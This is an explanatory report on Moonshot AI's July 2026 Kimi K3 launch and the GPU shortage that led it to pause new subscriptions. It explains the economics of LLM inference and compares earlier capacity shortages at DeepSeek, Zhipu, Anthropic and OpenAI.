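# Kimi K3 and Moonshot AI's GPU shortage of July 2026

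## Moonshot AI and what it takes to run a large language model

On 16 July 2026, the Beijing company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, a large language model with 2.8 trillion parameters, the learned numbers that determine how a model turns input into output. Within about two days, demand had nearly reached the capacity of the company's chips, and on 19 July Moonshot stopped selling new subscriptions. "Our GPUs are feeling it," the company wrote on X, according to The Next Web's *Kimi K3 is so popular Moonshot ran out of GPUs*. GPUs (graphics processing units) are the most common kind of accelerator, a specialised chip for training and running large models.

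### The company and its products

Yang Zhilin founded Moonshot in 2023 with three fellow alumni of Tsinghua University, Zhang Yutao, Zhou Xinyu and Wu Yuxin, and announced its first chatbot, Kimi, that October, according to The Wire China's *Who is Moonshot AI* (2025). It remains a small company, with roughly 300 employees by the count in NDTV's *Who Is Yang Zhilin?*

Moonshot's valuation rose quickly in the half-year before K3. It was $4.3 billion at the end of December 2025. Bloomberg Law's *China's Moonshot AI Seeks $30 Billion Value in New Funding Talks* (2026) reported that by early June a round led by the delivery company Meituan was about to close at a $20 billion valuation, and that Moonshot had already begun talks about the next one. TechNode's *Moonshot AI reportedly closes $3.5 billion round at $35 billion valuation* (2026) reported that the next round raised about $3.5 billion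 in late July at a $35 billion valuation.

Revenue was much smaller but also growing fast. Annual recurring revenue, the usual measure, projects the current rate of repeat income over a full year. Wang Xinyu, a partner at the investment firm Meituan Longzhu, put Moonshot's at over $100 million in early March and over $200 million in April, in TechNode's *Kimi reaches $30 billion valuation after sixfold increase in half a year* (2026). Unnamed insiders in ChinaTechNews's *China’s Moonshot plans IPO in 6 months after AI breakthrough* (2026) said it reached $300 million in June, or about $25 million a month.

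Moonshot sells its models in two ways. A monthly membership covers the Kimi chatbot on the web and in an app, Kimi Work, and Kimi Code, a service that programmers use from a command line or inside their code editor. Businesses and developers mostly use the API, a connection through which their own software sends requests to the model, and pay for the amount of text processed. Moonshot AI's *API troubleshooting* describes the two as separate billing systems, with no transfer of credit between them. The API made up 70% of revenue by July, according to DIGITIMES's *Moonshot AI welcomes Musk challenge as enterprise API revenue hits 70%* (2026). Memberships, which Moonshot closed to newcomers, therefore brought in at most about 30%.

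Moonshot also publishes the parameters, or weights, of its models, so anyone with enough hardware can run them under the terms of a licence. Such models are called open-weight. Moonshot did not publish K3's weights until 27 July, so every request for the model before then went to the company.

### From a question to an answer

Running a trained model to answer users is called inference, or serving. The model reads and writes text as tokens, each about three quarters of an English word. It works in two stages. In the first, called prefill, it processes all the input tokens in parallel and produces the first token of the answer. In the second, called decode, it produces the remaining tokens one at a time, because each one depends on all the tokens before it.

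The two stages strain different parts of the chip. Prefill involves large calculations that keep the arithmetic units busy. Patel and Singh (2026) explain in *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* that during decode, the chip loads the weights from memory, uses them once to produce a single token, then loads them again for the next. The arithmetic units are idle for much of that time, and memory speed limits how fast the chip produces tokens.

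The weights have to sit in the accelerator's own fast memory because generating each token requires a pass through them. LLaMA-2 70B, an older Meta model with 70 billion parameters, has 140 gigabytes (GB) of weights at two bytes per parameter, and a 500-token answer requires about 500 passes. If the weights were on a disk or in the server's ordinary memory, every pass would wait for 140 GB to cross a much slower connection. A chip with 80 GB of memory cannot hold this model, so operators split it across several chips and need fast links between them.

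Memory also has to hold something for each user. While processing text, the model computes a set of intermediate results for every token, called keys and values, and consults them again for every later token. Keeping them in memory (the KV cache) saves recomputing them. The size of the cache in bytes is

2 × layers × key-value heads × head size × tokens × 2

where the first 2 counts keys and values, the last is the number of bytes per stored figure, and heads are the parallel units that relate tokens to one another. For LLaMA-2 70B this comes to about a third of a megabyte per token. Patel and Singh's figures are 1.3 GB for a session of 4,000 tokens and 42.9 GB for one of 128,000, a length beyond what that model can actually handle but ordinary for newer ones.

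*Mooncake* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes the platform that serves Kimi. Moonshot's engineers tested it using a stand-in with the same architecture, on servers with eight 80 GB chips each. Each server has 640 GB of memory, and the weights leave 500 GB of it free. That is enough for more than 350 sessions of 4,000 tokens or 11 sessions of 128,000, though somewhat fewer fit in practice because the calculations also need memory. A user who loads a large body of code into a session can take up as much memory as thirty people asking short questions.

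A provider can avoid repeating some of the work. Each new message in a conversation is sent with the whole conversation before it, and thousands of requests may open with the same instructions. Prefix caching stores the results of processing these openings and reuses them. Qin and colleagues studied an hour's sample of Kimi traffic, containing 23,608 requests with an average of 8,590 input tokens and 182 output tokens. They found that a large enough cache could supply stored results for about 55% of the blocks of input text. They report that Mooncake as a whole let Kimi handle 75% more requests under real workloads.

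Many large models use a design called mixture of experts to reduce the arithmetic they perform. The model contains many sub-networks, called experts, and each token passes through only a few of them. Mixtral 8×7B, from the French company Mistral, has 46.7 billion parameters but uses 12.9 billion for any one token. All the experts must still stay loaded, because the next token may need any of them, so Mixtral takes up 93.4 GB of memory. K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters that must be held in memory.

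### Sharing the chips among users

Loading the weights for one user's token is wasteful when the same load could serve many users. Providers therefore group requests into batches and advance all of them by one token with each pass. Erdil (2025), in *Inference economics of language models*, gives the simplest version of the arithmetic, for a model on a single chip with short inputs:

time per token = the larger of (bytes of weights ÷ memory speed) and (2 × parameters × batch size ÷ arithmetic speed)

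Suppose a chip can read 3 trillion bytes and perform 900 trillion operations a second, and the model has 8 billion parameters at two bytes each. Reading the weights takes 5.3 milliseconds, and the arithmetic for one user's next token takes about 0.018 milliseconds, so the chip can serve 300 users at once before the arithmetic takes as long as the reading. With one user, each token uses 5.3 milliseconds of chip time. With 300 users, each token uses a three-hundredth of that, and nobody's answer slows down. Beyond 300, each additional user slows everyone's answers, and the chip time per token stops falling.

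This version leaves out the KV cache. Each user in the batch has a separate cache, and the chip must read all of them at each step, so real services run into the trade-off sooner. Qin and colleagues found that the time per step rises with batch size, but less than proportionally, so doubling the batch produces more text per second in total while each user's text arrives more slowly. They stop enlarging a batch when the gap between tokens would exceed a set target or when the caches fill the memory.

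An operator short of chips can deliberately use larger batches to serve more people with the same hardware, so the first symptom of a shortage may be only slow output.

### Why supply lags behind demand

Demand for a model can multiply within a day, and it varies with the time of day even in quiet weeks. The supply of chips changes more slowly because they have to be ordered and delivered, or rented under contract. Qin and colleagues wrote in 2024 that renting extra machines at busy hours was "typically unfeasible" for Kimi because the supply of GPUs was uncertain, and that requests were growing far faster than the cluster. Patel and Singh, citing an International Energy Agency analysis, write that a shortage of high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory built into AI chips, emerged in 2025 and should last at least until the end of 2027.

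US export controls further limit Chinese companies by restricting sales to China of the most advanced AI processors, which are best suited to training and running large models. Since October 2022, exporters have needed a licence from the US Commerce Department for chips above certain performance thresholds, which Washington has revised several times. The Mooncake tests used A800s, a version of Nvidia's A100 that the company made for China, with slower links between chips to comply with the first set of rules. "We knew we didn't have the luxury to simply scale up compute," Moonshot's president, Yutong Zhang, said in early 2026. Gordon (2026), in *Moonshot’s Kimi K3 pushes Chinese AI into Fable-level territory*, connects this remark with the controls. Which chips Moonshot could use that year is disputed.

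### What happens near full capacity

A service does not run smoothly up to 100% of capacity and then stop. Queueing theory shows why. In its simplest model, a single server handles requests that arrive at random and take varying amounts of time, and the average time from arrival to completion is

average service time ÷ (1 − utilisation)

If a request takes 10 seconds to process on average, a server that is busy half the time returns it in an average of 20 seconds, including the wait. At 90% utilisation this rises to 100 seconds, and at 99% to 1,000 seconds, or nearly 17 minutes, even though going from 90% to 99% takes only 10% more requests. A busy server has little idle time to clear the backlog from a random burst, so requests from one burst are still waiting when the next arrives. A cluster that handles many requests in parallel can keep waits short at higher utilisation, but they still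 rise steeply as it approaches 100%. At 100% and above, the queue keeps growing and the operator has to turn requests away.

Mooncake makes that decision when a request arrives. Its scheduler estimates how long the user would wait for the first token, and if no machine can meet the target, it returns error 429, "Too Many Requests". It refuses requests early because the prefill work is wasted if the decode machines then have no room. The first version of early refusal used the current load on the decode machines, but the admitted requests reached those machines only later. On a cluster of 20 machines, the scheduler therefore alternated between admitting too many requests and too few, and the load swung back and forth between the prefill and decode machines. Qin and colleagues reduced the swings by having the scheduler predict the decode load instead.

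Kimi Code users see the refusal as a message that "the engine is currently overloaded". Moonshot AI's *Error Reference* attributes it to requests exceeding inference capacity, which is most likely between 14:00 and 17:00 on weekdays. For API customers, Moonshot AI's *Error codes* adds that topping up an account or moving to a higher tier does not help. The same error code, 429, also covers a separate problem with a different remedy, in which customers have used up their own allowance.

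Even the overload message is imperfect evidence of too few chips. A Kimi Code user reported in a thread on Moonshot's forum, *Frequent "The engine is currently overloaded" errors even during low-traffic hours*, that 30 to 40% of requests failed with this message, at quiet times as well as busy ones, and suspected that the system was misrouting them.

### Flat fees and heavy users

Before K3, according to Moonshot AI's *Pricing details*, paid memberships cost $19, $39, $99 or $199 a month. K3 launched on the API at $15 per million output tokens, so $19 buys a little under 1.3 million. An occasional chat user who receives 100,000 tokens a month would owe $1.50 on the API, while someone whose coding agent writes 10 million would owe $150, before counting the input. On a $19 plan without limits, both would pay $19. API prices are not Moonshot's costs, but the gap illustrates the risk of selling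 such a plan, because the income from each subscriber is fixed and the load is not. The plan also appeals most to the heaviest users. Under per-token billing, heavy users pay more as their load rises, and they have more reason to economise. The extra revenue cannot provide more chips the same week, but it helps to pay for them later.

Sellers of flat-rate plans protect themselves with quotas. Kimi Code has one limit for each five-hour window and another for the month. It used to count requests, so a one-line question used as much of the quota as a request containing an entire codebase. It later switched to counting tokens. A reply in the forum thread *Error code* defends the change as better value for users whose requests reuse cached text. Tokens measure load more closely than requests do, but still only roughly. *Computational Challenges in Token Economics* (2026) points out that the cost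 of serving a token depends on the stage of inference, the length of the text, the batch it shares and whether its context is already in the cache.

A quota caps each subscriber's load, but the total load also depends on the number of subscribers. Moonshot froze that number when it ran short of GPUs in July 2026.

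## Capacity shortages at AI companies before July 2026

Moonshot had run short of capacity at least twice before K3, and competitors in China and the United States had also had shortages. OpenAI's ChatGPT and API broke down in November 2023, days after the company introduced its GPT-4 Turbo model. The South China Morning Post's *Outage hits Chinese chatbot of tech unicorn Moonshot AI* attributed the failure to surging user interest. Moonshot had a similar failure four months later.

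### Kimi, March 2024

In March 2024, Moonshot announced that Kimi could handle 2 million Chinese characters in a conversation, up from 200,000. At 9:30 one Wednesday morning that month, the company noticed an "abnormal continuous increase in system traffic". Half an hour later, businesses that used its models through the developer platform began to get errors. The outage lasted at least two days. The South China Morning Post says it began on the day of the announcement, while Dong (2024), a reporter at TechNode, says it began up to 72 hours later. Visits to Kimi's website and app quadrupled that month to 12.6 million, according to figures that Dong cites.

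Moonshot blamed the traffic, but the new feature probably also added to the load because the people who came to try it used unusually large amounts of memory. A user who filled the new limit would have needed about ten times as much memory for the KV cache as one who filled the old limit.

Moonshot prioritized traffic from the developer platform and gave chatbot users the remaining capacity while its engineers worked on adding more. Architects' Tech Alliance's *Why Kimi Is Redefining China’s AI Large‑Model Landscape* reports five expansions. That article is a condensed reprint that gives no dates or sizes for them, so it is weak evidence for anything except that Moonshot added capacity more than once. Moonshot had reportedly raised over $1 billion the month before, so money was not the obstacle.

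Other Chinese companies were short of chips that year. Fortune (2024), citing a report by The Information, reported that Chinese technology companies were rationing their AI services in June. One of them, the video platform Kuaishou, had to limit its number of users.

### DeepSeek, February 2025

DeepSeek, another Chinese startup, became famous worldwide in January 2025 with a model that rivalled OpenAI's. In early February it stopped letting API customers add credit because it was short of capacity. API customers pay in advance, so a freeze on top-ups keeps new ones out and reduces the load gradually as existing customers run out of credit.

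DeepSeek reopened top-ups after nearly three weeks. Servers would still be constrained during the daytime, a company representative told customers in a WeChat group, according to The Japan Times. Competition may have affected the timing, as Alibaba launched a preview of its QwQ-Max model the same day and ByteDance was testing its own reasoning model.

### Zhipu, January to April 2026

Zhipu, a Beijing company also known as Z.ai, sells a subscription for programmers called the GLM Coding Plan. After it released the GLM-4.7 model, new users arrived faster than it could add capacity, and subscribers got errors and slow responses at peak times. On 21 January 2026, Zhipu announced that from 23 January it would cut daily sales of new subscriptions to 20% of their previous level to protect existing users, according to Wallstreetcn's *Demand is too hot!* (2026). China Economic Review's *Computing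 constraints force Z.ai to restrict sign-ups for new AI product* reported that the company also promised to crack down on "malicious" use.

Such a cap slows the growth of the load but does not reduce the load itself. If Zhipu had been selling 1,000 subscriptions a day, it would still have added 200 a day under the cap, and existing subscribers could send as many requests as before.

Zhipu then released a larger model, GLM-5, on 12 February. It had 744 billion parameters, up from 355 billion, with 40 billion active for each token, up from 32 billion. Each copy therefore needed about twice as much memory for its weights at the same precision, and a quarter more arithmetic per token. Traffic surged within hours. Users faced queues and delays even though Zhipu had capped sales and expanded its clusters of Chinese-made chips several times, according to CnTechPost's *Zhipu launches global 'computing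 power partner' recruitment to address surging GLM-5 demand* (2026).

Zhipu also raised its prices on the day of the launch. *Chinese AI startup Zhipu hikes prices for coding plan as demand rises* (Li and Cash, 2026) reported an increase of at least 30% for the coding plan, with existing subscribers exempt. CnTechPost reported increases of 30% to 60% for the plan and 67% to 100% for the API. Higher prices discourage some new customers and raise more money from the rest, but the exemption gave current subscribers no new reason to use less. Four days later, Zhipu publicly asked chip makers, inference providers and companies with large pools of computing power for help.

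The shortage continued into the spring. Caixin's *Computing Shortage Forces Chinese AI Firms to Ration Services* (2026) reports that Zhipu refunded Coding Plan users on 13 April. Its details about individual companies come from AI-generated summaries published alongside the reporter's article, so they deserve less confidence than the article itself. Liu and Osawa's *China's AI Lab Zhipu Weighs Custom Chip* later reported that Zhipu was considering designing its own chip because demand and US export controls were making computing power a growing constraint. A new chip takes years to design and manufacture, so it could not have relieved the shortage in 2026.

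### Anthropic and OpenAI, March 2026

American companies also ran short of chips, even though they could buy the ones that export controls kept from Chinese companies. Anthropic gives users of its Claude models one usage allowance for each five-hour window and another for the week. On 26 March 2026, it made the five-hour allowance run out faster between 5 and 11 a.m. Pacific time on weekdays for free, Pro and Max users. The weekly allowance stayed the same, so users could do as much work in total if they moved some of it to other hours. Anthropic engineer Thariq Shihipar announced the change on X and advised users to run heavy background jobs off-peak, according to TechRadar's *Claude is limiting usage more aggressively during peak hours* (2026).

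Shihipar estimated that about 7% of users would reach limits they would not have reached before. PiunikaWeb (2026) reported that Pro subscribers were the most affected, while only about 2% of those on the highest plan, Max 20x, would notice a real difference. The change therefore mainly affected heavy users on the cheaper paid plans.

Anthropic had already given users a reason to avoid the same six hours. From 13 to 28 March, it doubled the five-hour allowance at all other times (Anthropic, *Claude March 2026 usage promotion*, 2026). The company presented this as a promotion, but it would also have moved some work out of the busy period. If that was part of the aim, it did not move enough, because Anthropic introduced the peak-hour limits before the offer ended.

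On 6 May (Ars Technica, *Anthropic raises Claude Code usage limits, credits new deal with SpaceX*, 2026), Anthropic announced that it would use all the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 1 data centre, which would give it over 220,000 Nvidia GPUs within the month. Because of the new capacity, Anthropic that day removed the peak-hour reduction for Pro and Max subscribers using Claude Code, its programming tool, and doubled their five-hour limits. The reduction had lasted just under six weeks. In July, however, Anthropic limited usage again, this time of a newer model, Fable 5.

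On 24 March, OpenAI said that it would close Sora, a video generation app launched the previous September. In a statement to Engadget for *OpenAI is shutting down its Sora video generation app* (2026), a spokesperson linked the decision to growing demand for compute. Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026) reported that Sora used a significant amount of compute at a time when all the leading AI companies were short of it.

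Sora's user count had also fallen from a peak of around a million to below 500,000, while the app cost roughly $1 million a day to run, according to a Wall Street Journal investigation cited in ARY News' *OpenAI Sora shutdown driven by massive costs and declining usage* (2026). That is more than $2 a day for each remaining user. Cost estimates vary widely, and Semafor's *OpenAI shuts down Sora gaming app* (2026) cites one from Forbes of $15 million a day. Sora might have survived the shortage if it had been popular, but a shortage makes an unpopular product harder to justify because other teams can use its chips.

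Closing Sora freed those chips only in stages. OpenAI shut the app on 26 April but scheduled the API to continue until 24 September, according to its *What to know about the Sora discontinuation*. Customers could spend their remaining credits on Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. Disney had agreed to license more than 200 characters for Sora and invest $1 billion in OpenAI, but the deal ended before any money changed hands.

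### Chinese companies, April 2026

By April, the shortage in China had spread well beyond a few popular startups. Caixin reported on 21 April that model developers and cloud providers were slowing their services, rationing access and raising prices. It also listed overloaded or suspended API services at the startups Zhipu, Moonshot and MiniMax, and a DeepSeek outage of nearly 12 hours in late March.

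Much of the extra demand came from AI agents, programs that use a model to work through a task in many steps. Zhipu's chief executive, Zhang Peng, said that agents such as OpenClaw needed tens or hundreds of times more tokens per task. The brokerage CITIC Securities found that weekly token use on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many companies' models, was seven to eight times higher in April than a year before. Anthropic also struggled with demand from OpenClaw, and on 4 April the head of Claude Code said that subscriptions would no longer support such outside tools.

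Chinese companies that rent out computing power were also short of it and rationed what they sold to customers. Alibaba Cloud stopped selling its basic coding package in April, and its premium package often sold out. Tencent Cloud and Baidu set periodic quotas to control heavy use. Earlier, during the Spring Festival holiday, Alibaba's Qwen unit suspended non-essential work in several departments, and ByteDance switched off a phone feature of its Doubao assistant to save chips.

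Moonshot released its K2.6 model during these shortages, on 20 April. K2.6 was particularly suited to heavy use because it could carry out long programming tasks and coordinate large groups of agents, according to Caixin's *Moonshot AI Launches New Model With Improved Coding and Agent Capabilities* (2026). *Kimi突然道歉，给出大额补偿* (刘, 2026) reports that as traffic grew, some paying users had to queue or temporarily lost access to features. Moonshot's system also miscounted agents' work and deducted too much from some users' quotas.

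On the evening of 22 April, Moonshot restored every user's monthly quota to 100%. The business magazine 中国企业家杂志's *Kimi半年三次道歉* (2026) records that the company also apologised for the throttling and the miscounting. The reset compensated users for the miscounting but could not shorten the queues. It may have lengthened them, because people who had nearly used up their quotas could start again.

刘 writes that the April trouble could still be seen as a brief surge after a launch. The Caixin summaries suggest a longer problem, since they report that Kimi had repeatedly restricted access, and Caixin published them only a day after K2.6 came out.

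### Lessons for a launch in July 2026

Demand surged within hours or days of the releases of GPT-4 Turbo, GLM-5 and two Moonshot products, Kimi's long-text upgrade and K2.6, so a company planning a July launch could have expected the same. Launches that go wrong get more news coverage, so these cases can't be used to estimate how often a launch causes a shortage, but they show how little time a company has to react. In 2024, Moonshot's developer platform went from unusual traffic to errors in half an hour, so a limit on sign-ups would have to be ready before release day. The company could start with a low daily cap and raise it as the load allowed. If demand was weaker than expected, it would lose some sales but could quickly raise the cap.

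Limiting sales alone would not have been enough. Zhipu had capped sales almost three weeks before GLM-5 came out, but the cap did not cover existing subscribers or API customers. A company would also have needed to reduce or shift the load from existing customers, as Anthropic did with its peak-hour limits. Moonshot's experience in April showed the need to test the quota system under heavy agent use beforehand, because users have little reason to accept tighter limits from a company that miscounts their usage.

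A company could not have counted on finding more chips after demand surged. DeepSeek's freeze lasted nearly three weeks, and daytime capacity was still tight when it ended. Zhipu was short of capacity for months. Anthropic's limits ended with a deal for an entire data centre of Nvidia GPUs, which export controls would have made difficult for a Chinese company to copy. It was safer to secure capacity before the launch or to release the model to fewer people at first.

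The company would also have had to decide which customers should bear the cost of a shortage, and the earlier cases offered several options.

| Lever | Example | Who bears the cost |
|---|---|---|
| Stop sales | DeepSeek's API top-ups, February 2025 | New customers, existing ones whose credit runs out, and the company, which loses revenue |
| Cap sales | Zhipu's Coding Plan, January 2026 | Would-be subscribers, and existing ones if the service stays slow |
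| Raise prices | Zhipu, February 2026 | New subscribers and API customers |
| Limit peak hours | Anthropic, March 2026 | Heavy users who work at those hours, especially on cheaper plans |
| Cut quotas | Tencent Cloud and Baidu, by April 2026 | The heaviest users |
| Drop a product | OpenAI's Sora, March 2026 | That product's users and business partners |

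## The launch of Kimi K3 and the pause in subscriptions, 16 to 26 July 2026

Moonshot released K3 on Thursday 16 July 2026 on the Kimi website and app, in Kimi Work and Kimi Code, and on the API, according to its launch post, Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* (2026). Notebookcheck's *Kimi K3* reported that people without a paid membership could also try it. Moonshot announced no cap on new memberships in the launch post, but it stopped selling them three days later.

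Most reports date K3's release to 16 July, but Caixin's *Kimi K3 Demand Surge Forces Moonshot AI to Pause Sign-Ups* (2026) uses 17 July because it was already that day in Beijing when K3 came out.

### Rankings, prices and publicity

Moonshot placed K3 behind Claude Fable 5 and GPT 5.6 Sol, the leading models from Anthropic and OpenAI, and ahead of the other models it had tested. K3 ranked higher on Arena, an outside platform for comparing AI models, where it took first place in front-end code, the part of a website or app that users see. It scored 1,679, ahead of Fable 5, according to Liu and Zhang (2026) in *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 suspends new subscriptions after 48-hour requested visit surge*. 赵, in *Kimi：算力紧缺，即日起暂停C端新用户订阅*, reported that Moonshot's previous model had ranked 18th and that K3 led in six of the ranking's seven front-end categories. Arena's chief executive, Anastasios Angelopoulos,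 said K3 "may be the single biggest release of the year".

Broader tests ranked K3 near the top but not first. *Kimi K3* (2026), by the testing company Artificial Analysis, gave the model 57 on the company's Intelligence Index, comparable to Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. On launch day, Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026) cautioned that early benchmarks and viral demonstrations might overstate how reliably K3 handled real work. This caution probably did little to reduce demand in the first days, because people had to use the model to judge it for themselves.

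K3's price was also attractive compared with American models. It cost $15 per million output tokens on the API, compared with $50 for Fable 5 (Gordon, 2026, *Markets may have just experienced their second DeepSeek shock*). Prices per token can mislead because models use different numbers of tokens for the same job, so Artificial Analysis (2026) also compared the cost of completing a task on its index.

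| Model | Cost per task |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | $1.80 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $1.04 |
| Kimi K3 | $0.94 |
| GLM-5.2 | $0.32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | $0.04 |

By this measure K3 was about half the price of Opus 4.8 but only slightly cheaper than Sol. It cost far more than the other Chinese models, which were better options for customers who only wanted cheap tokens. K3 appealed to people who wanted a model nearly as good as the best American ones at a lower price, and many of them were programmers.

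K3 became financial news on Friday 17 July, when shares in the chipmaker TSMC fell by 7% and those of Moonshot's competitor Zhipu by almost 30%, although Gordon points out that a sell-off in chip stocks had already begun. Moonshot also had a stand for K3 at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai, which was under way that day. It is not known how many users came because of the rankings, the price or the headlines.

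Some of them were certainly paying. On 18 July, Moonshot's president, Yutong Zhang, said that annual recurring revenue had risen more on 17 July than on any previous day, according to 凤凰网科技's *Kimi K3发布三天后暂停新会员订阅，月之暗面称算力已逼近极限* (2026). The report gives no amount.

Even if the amount were known, revenue would be a poor guide to the load on Moonshot's chips. A new $19 membership adds $228 to annual recurring revenue whether the member sends one question a month or uses up the whole quota. The API price had also risen from $4 per million output tokens for K2.6 to $15 for K3. If Moonshot counts API sales in the figure, a customer who switched from K2.6 to K3 and generated the same number of output tokens would have brought in 3.75 times as much revenue from output.

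### The notice of 19 July

Moonshot announced the pause late on Sunday 19 July, in a Chinese notice and a shorter English post on X. 第一财经's *月之暗面Kimi：算力紧缺，即日起暂停C端新用户订阅* (2026) reported it at 22:58 Beijing time.

Moonshot wrote in English that K3 had received "far more love than we expected" and that two days of demand had brought the company "close to the limits of our current capacity", as quoted in ABC News' *China's new AI model halts new subscriptions as demand swamps capacity* (2026). Moonshot had therefore temporarily paused new subscriptions and would "reopen new subscription spots in batches" as it added capacity. Existing subscribers were not affected.

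The Chinese notice, which 杨 (2026), in *月之暗面Kimi：算力紧缺，即日起暂停C端新用户订阅*, reproduced in full, is more specific. Moonshot made these points in it:

- Over the past 48 hours, requests had far exceeded its forecasts and were approaching the limit of its existing cluster.
- It was suspending new consumer subscriptions with immediate effect.
- It would put all its existing computing power into serving current subscribers, whose full benefits would continue.
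- It was expanding capacity at full speed and would open more places as new capacity arrived, until normal sales resumed.
- For later subscribers, it would separate the main Kimi benefits (the website, the app and Kimi Work) from those of Kimi Code.

TechNode and Subscription Insider's *Moonshot AI Pauses New Kimi Subscriptions to Protect Existing Members* (2026) both changed the timing slightly by referring to the first 48 hours after the launch. Moonshot wrote "the past 48 hours", which ran from Friday evening to Sunday evening in Beijing. K3 had been out for hours by Friday evening, so Moonshot was describing pressure over the whole weekend, not a spike at release that had already passed.

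Moonshot said only that demand was close to the limit of its computing capacity. Other reports overstated the load. Caixin wrote that demand had "overwhelmed" that capacity, and ABC News described it as swamped in its headline. Users can face long waits even when demand is below the limit.

The Chinese version of the notice also limits the suspension to consumers, while the English one refers simply to new subscriptions. The Chinese version's promise to give subscribers all existing computing power cannot be literally true, since Moonshot went on selling K3 through the API. *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 faces GPU crunch amid US-China tech rivalry* (Shen, 2026) reported the API service the next day, and the API brought in most of Moonshot's revenue. Moonshot more plausibly meant that subscribers would get priority, which is how both 凤凰网科技 and ABC News put it. Moonshot did not explain whom subscribers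 would have priority over, or by how much.

The Chinese version also contains a formal apology, where the English version instead has the line about the GPUs "feeling it". Moonshot apologised to people who had come with high hopes and been disappointed, and thanked those who had been patient. The apology amounts to an admission that the service had already fallen short for some users.

#### What stayed open

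Neither version mentions the API. Moonshot kept selling API access, unlike DeepSeek in February 2025, so programmers who could not buy a membership could still pay by the token. The pause may therefore have moved some demand to the API instead of removing it. Heavy users would have had to pay much more there, which gave them a reason to use less or wait.

Existing members kept their accounts and quotas, so the pause stopped new members from adding to the load but did not reduce the load from existing ones. Moonshot did not mention free users in the Chinese notice. If the company meant what it wrote about subscribers, free users were the obvious people to turn away at busy times.

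Moonshot planned to split its membership into separate plans for Kimi and Kimi Code. Under the single membership, it could not know whether a new subscriber would ask a few questions a day or run a coding agent for hours. With separate plans, it could reopen subscriptions to many chat users while keeping Kimi Code closed or opening it slowly. Moonshot said the split would help it match computing power to use more precisely.

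By 21 July, according to Subscription Insider, Moonshot had given no timetable for reopening subscriptions. On the day of the pause, Alibaba had announced that a competing model, the 2.4-trillion-parameter Qwen 3.8, was coming soon.

### Launch choices that added to the load

K3 is an expensive model to run because of its size, but several decisions about the launch raised the load further.

Moonshot initially offered K3 only at maximum "thinking effort", the setting that controls how much reasoning the model writes before it answers. Each reasoning token occupies the chips during decode just as an answer token does. If K3 writes 3,000 tokens of reasoning before a 300-token answer to a simple question, it produces 3,300 tokens, eleven times as many as the answer alone. Moonshot said in the launch post that low and high settings would come in later updates, so in the first days users could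 not reduce the amount of reasoning, even for easy questions.

It is hard to say how much this added. K3 used 21% fewer output tokens than K2.6 on Artificial Analysis' index. Dean Ball, an AI policy writer who had recently joined OpenAI, found K3 "very token hungry", though he described his use as fairly limited. The index is better evidence for comparing the two models because both did the same tasks. But it does not show how many tokens a lower setting would have saved, and the saving would probably have been largest on everyday questions that need little reasoning.

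Moonshot had a commercial reason to accept the extra load. It had run all its published benchmarks at maximum effort, so a lower default would have given new users a weaker model than the one they had read about. It could have made a shorter mode the default and offered maximum effort as an option, but it would have needed the shorter mode ready on launch day.

Moonshot also held back the weights until 27 July, so for the eleven days after launch other companies could not run K3 on their own chips and take some of the traffic. Customers who used K3 through the intermediary OpenRouter still added to the load on Moonshot.

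Releasing the weights earlier might not have helped much in the first week. Moonshot wrote that it was using the time before the release to work out technical details with inference partners and the maintainers of open-source serving software. It had written new prefix-caching code for vLLM, one of the most widely used of these programs, and planned to publish it with the model. Without this code, a company that received the weights on 16 July would have had more work to do before it could serve K3 efficiently, and it would also have needed a great deal of hardware. In any case, outside hosts could have reduced the load only on the API, because Kimi members use Moonshot's own website and apps, which run on capacity Moonshot provides.

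Moonshot's choice of customers was another factor. It promoted K3 above all for long programming tasks carried out "with minimal human oversight", and made it available in Kimi Code from the first day. A coding agent sends its next request as soon as it has finished with the last one, while someone chatting with a model stops to read each answer. One person can also run several agents at a time.

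In one well-publicised experiment, Max Weinbach asked a group of K3 agents to recreate Apple's macOS 27 in a web browser. They were still working three hours later, and the whole job used 60% of his monthly Kimi allowance, according to his posts in thezvi's *On Kimi K3*. The task was unusually demanding, and his monthly quota would not have covered a second run. But a monthly quota does not stop members from using much of it in the same few days, and they are most curious just after a launch. Kimi Code's five-hour limit spreads the work out somewhat.

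Coding agents resend much of the same text with every request. Moonshot says that in coding work its API found more than 90% of the input already in its cache, so it did not have to repeat most of the prefill work for those tokens. Caching does not reduce the decode work of generating new reasoning and code, so coding use and the maximum-effort setting compounded each other's effect on the load.

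Free access also brought in users who added load but no revenue, though they were the easiest to refuse. If Moonshot had released the model in stages, starting with paying members or a limited number of new ones, it could have measured how much each group used before admitting the next. Moonshot has not published its traffic by product, so nobody outside the company can rank these choices by how much they contributed to the shortage. The thinking setting was probably the easiest to change, because offering a shorter mode required no new chips or help from other companies.

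### What users experienced

Complaints about access began around the launch weekend. In one of the posts that thezvi collected, Danielle Fong wrote that she was "still waiting for a single response", though she got one after several retries. Another user called K3 "unusable right now via openrouter" because it was slow and kept cutting out. The economist Robin Hanson found the free version "always too busy". Petr Baudis asked whether anyone was managing to use K3 for anything, though he later got a few requests through.

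A blogger selected these complaints from social media, and people whose requests went smoothly had less reason to post, so the complaints cannot show what share of requests failed. They do suggest that more than one product had trouble. One complaint was about OpenRouter, whose customers use the API, which Moonshot had not suspended. The API therefore seems to have had problems while it was open, but that user's interrupted connection could also have been OpenRouter's fault.

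TechRadar's *I tried to test China's newest ChatGPT rival but couldn't get in*, an opinion piece by Graham Barlow, describes a similar problem in the iPhone app. Barlow had downloaded Kimi to compare it with ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, but before he could do so, the app showed a message to the effect that too many people were already using it. He took this as a sign of an industry-wide problem, because even the best models are useful only if companies have enough servers and GPUs to run them.

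The pause in subscriptions prevented people from buying a membership. Barlow ran into a separate problem, congestion in the app, which could prevent any user from getting an answer. The article appeared on 27 July 2026, eight days after the notice. If Barlow tried the app shortly before then, the pause had not ended the congestion after a week, at least for him. One person's experience cannot show how common the message was.

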